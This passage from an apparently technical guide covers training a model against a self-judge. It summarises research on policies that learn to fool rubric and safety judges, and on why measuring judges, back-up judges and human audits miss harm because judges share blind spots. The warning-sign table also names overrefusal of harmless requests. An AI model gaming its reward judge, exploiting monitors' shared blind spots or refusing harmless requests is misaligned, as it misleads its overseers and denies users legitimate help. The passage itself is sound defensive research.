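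Another check needs no outside judge during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* has the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compares the probability it gives those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write as if it could always see the rubric. In four runs on medical and scientific questions, the gap closely tracked scores from a panel of stronger judges, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With a weak training judge, the gap stopped shrinking around the time real progress stopped, although the training judge's scores kept rising. The check can't reveal a flaw in the rubric itself, or harm that neither the rubric nor the policy recognises.

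Before relying on any of these signals, a developer could test them on a judge with a known fault. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed that plants biases in a judge so that researchers can study how the trained model exploits them. If the monitoring doesn't detect a planted bias, it probably won't detect one that arises naturally.

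### Probabilities or yes/no verdicts

The form of the reward also affected the outcome. Lee, Moon and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with the same judge but rounded its estimated probability of harm, so that an answer earned 1 if the probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Passed harm rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Yet the policies did better than the original model on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have accepted this reward.

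One likely reason is that yes/no rewards give GRPO less to learn from. With rounded rewards, all eight answers got the same reward in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70–75% when the rewards were probabilities. Bansal and colleagues found a similar difference in query rewriting, where 6.5% of groups had varying rewards under a yes/no reward and 44% did under their graded one. They recommend tracking this variation during training, because its collapse is an early sign that learning has stalled.

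The evidence against yes/no rewards is still limited to two runs on one model. In a related experiment, yes/no verdicts from GPT-4o-mini led to small, non-significant increases in passed harm on Llama and small decreases on Qwen.

Using probabilities as rewards also carries a risk that is greater for a self-judge. GRPO magnifies small differences between otherwise tied answers, so a slight preference for familiar wording can determine an update that would have been zero with yes/no verdicts. Graded rewards don't prevent exploitation either. Wang's judges based their rewards on how much more probable "yes" was than "no", and the policies still learned to fool them. For a self-judge, it makes sense to start with probabilities but run a short comparison with yes/no rewards, tracking how much harmful content the judge passes in each.

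Combining probabilities with a reward for helpfulness on ordinary prompts gave the best overall results. The share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded against Llama fell from 28.7% to 1.7% in one run and 3.3% in the other. In comparisons of ordinary answers, the two trained models beat the original 59% and 53% of the time, whereas models trained without the helpfulness reward lost to it. The refusal rate on borderline requests rose from 29% to 43% in one run and fell to 23% in the other.

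The results also varied a lot within a run. In one Llama run without the helpfulness reward, HarmBench attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300. A developer should therefore test several checkpoints, not just the last one.

### After training: an audit by people

For the final stage, two people labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. These included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final labels marked 13% of the 60 as harmful, so Qwen3Guard, the measuring judge, had overstated the remaining harm by a factor of seven or more. Measuring judges may be more useful for detecting a trend than for estimating how much harm remains. This audit couldn't test the trend because every answer came from the end of training. Labelling a similar sample from the first steps would make that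 possible.

Jev confidently passed 10 answers that people marked as harmful. GPT-4o-mini, the back-up judge, caught none of them. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one and missed the rest. A back-up judge is therefore poor protection against confident misses, even if the developer shows it every answer. GPT-4o-mini did better on the answers where Jev was uncertain, catching 7 of 9 harmful ones, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

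But these 10 answers may not all be clear failures. Overall, the two annotators agreed only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed most on answers that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, and they never both marked a confident miss as harmful. The final label usually followed one designated annotator. Some of the misses are probably borderline cases on which careful people disagree, so an audit needs a written policy on what counts as harmful and a way to settle disputes.

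Small audits can also miss a lot of harm. If people examine a random 300 of the answers the judge passed and find nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful answers among those it passed could still be as high as about 1%. For a self-judge, most of the sample should come from answers it passed to prompts that the starting model often handled badly, because its mistakes do the most damage there.

### Choosing the measuring judge

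A measuring judge is only useful if it catches harm that the reward judge misses. Suppose the reward judge passes 40 harmful answers. A measuring judge that misses 10% of harmful answers, independently of the reward judge, will catch 36 of them. A related model that shares half of the reward judge's misses will catch only 20, so the developer will report about half the true amount of harm. The error can also grow during training, because harmful answers that the reward judge passes become more common, and related models tend to pass them too.

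Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 349 models answered about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8. Models used as judges also overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own developer.

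When the reward judge is a frozen copy of the policy, the judge used to measure results should come from a different developer and a different base model, so that it isn't closely related to either. Lee, Moon and colleagues only partly did this, because Qwen3Guard, one of their measuring judges, comes from the same family as one of their two policies. Their second measuring judge, gpt-oss-120b, is the better check on the Qwen runs.

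But a judge from a different model family may still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), language models that graded the same material as Jev repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors.

Adding more judges helps less than you might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

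effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 test items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous approval from nine models is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

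Several training studies have used models from outside the trained model's family as measuring judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to check a Qwen policy. When GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards for medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three outside models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Even then, judges that saw no rubric preferred the original model's answers, which were shorter and more accurate. The measuring judge should therefore also assess some answers without the rubric, in case the rubric omits something important.

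A more reassuring example comes from *T²-GRPO*, a method for training a model to talk with people who have dementia. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen policy, and DeepSeek-V3.2 then re-scored 2,000 of the trained policy's conversations with simulated patients. The two judges disagreed on safety in only 47 conversations (kappa 0.87). This agreement is strong, but weaker than 47 in 2,000 suggests. If both judges flagged conversations at about the same rate, these figures imply that each flagged roughly 200, and that the Qwen judge passed about 12% of those DeepSeek flagged. The comparison also can't detect harm that both judges miss.

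Developers should also use the measuring judge to help decide which version of the policy to keep. In the self-driving experiment in *Keep or Roll Back?*, a judge kept outside the training loop rejected all 15 new versions, while the loop's own critic kept some. But if a developer repeatedly picks the checkpoint that scores best with the measuring judge, the selected checkpoints will start to reflect that judge's mistakes too. Developers should therefore not use the answers for the human audit to choose a checkpoint.

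### When fixing one bias creates another

A developer who corrects a bias in the judge cannot confirm that the bias is gone by testing the judge again on the same labelled answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score from a fixed test set can show whether a correction has removed a bias or replaced it with another, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

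To demonstrate the problem, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO against a reward model and subtracted points for every token in an answer. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither changed without the penalty, so the penalty caused both shifts. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the damage.

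The proof rests on a gap between what the test measures and what training produces. The ideal policy depends on both the reward and the reference model, as the earlier formula shows, but the scores on a fixed test set depend only on the reward and the answers in the set. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases with the same test answers, reward, correction and true quality, but with different reference models. Every test score is identical, yet training leads to a different result in each case:

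| | Other irrelevant features stay the same | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | The correction works | The correction helps but has a side effect |
| True quality falls | The correction goes too far | A new bias replaces the old one |

For example, suppose a self-judge is too lenient towards harmful answers that are written as cheerful numbered steps or that contain reassuring disclaimers. The developer corrects the bias towards numbered steps, and results on the test set confirm that it is gone. Training may now favour harmful answers with disclaimers if the starting model often adds them, but the correction may be enough if it almost never does.

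Lamparth and colleagues also proved that a different test can separate the four outcomes. The developer trains one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then compares the two policies' own answers for true quality and for changes in other features. A short training run is enough. Having the judge pick the best of several answers is an alternative that takes less compute. The researchers recommend using at least two starting models and tracking at least length, expressed confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it worked.

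This applies to the corrections for self-preference described earlier, such as rewording answers, steering the judge's activations and subtracting a familiarity bonus. A safety version of the test would also need people or outside judges to measure true quality. It can only detect changes in features someone decided to track.

### Warning signs and what to do next

Most warning signs have more than one possible cause, so the table lists the most likely one for each, along with a step that would help confirm or fix it.

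| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, the judge's confident errors are nearly all false passes | The judge has a blind spot that the policy could exploit | Sort the misses by kind and estimate each kind's exposure |
| The judge passes more of the policy's harmful answers than of another model's | Self-preference, or harmful answers that are harder to recognise | Have an outside judge score both sets |
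| The share of harm that passes rises but the amount falls | Training removes the harm that the judge detects first | Continue, and have people audit what remains |
| The amount of harm that passes rises | The policy is exploiting the judge | Stop, return to an earlier checkpoint and change the judge or the form of the reward |
| The reward rises but the measuring judge's scores stay flat or fall | The answers are becoming more convincing without getting better | Have people label recent passes, and try making the judge commit to its own assessment first |
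| Two measuring judges show different trends | One of them may share the reward judge's blind spot | Have people label the answers on which the two disagree |
| Most groups get identical rewards | The verdicts are too coarse, or the policy always succeeds or always fails on those prompts | Try probabilities or a rubric, and check a sample of the tied groups |
| Attack success falls but refusals of harmless requests rise | The reward favours refusal too strongly | Add a helpfulness reward and more harmless prompts |
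| A correction works on the test set but the trained policy's style changes | A new bias may have replaced the old one | Compare policies trained with and without the correction, using two starting models |
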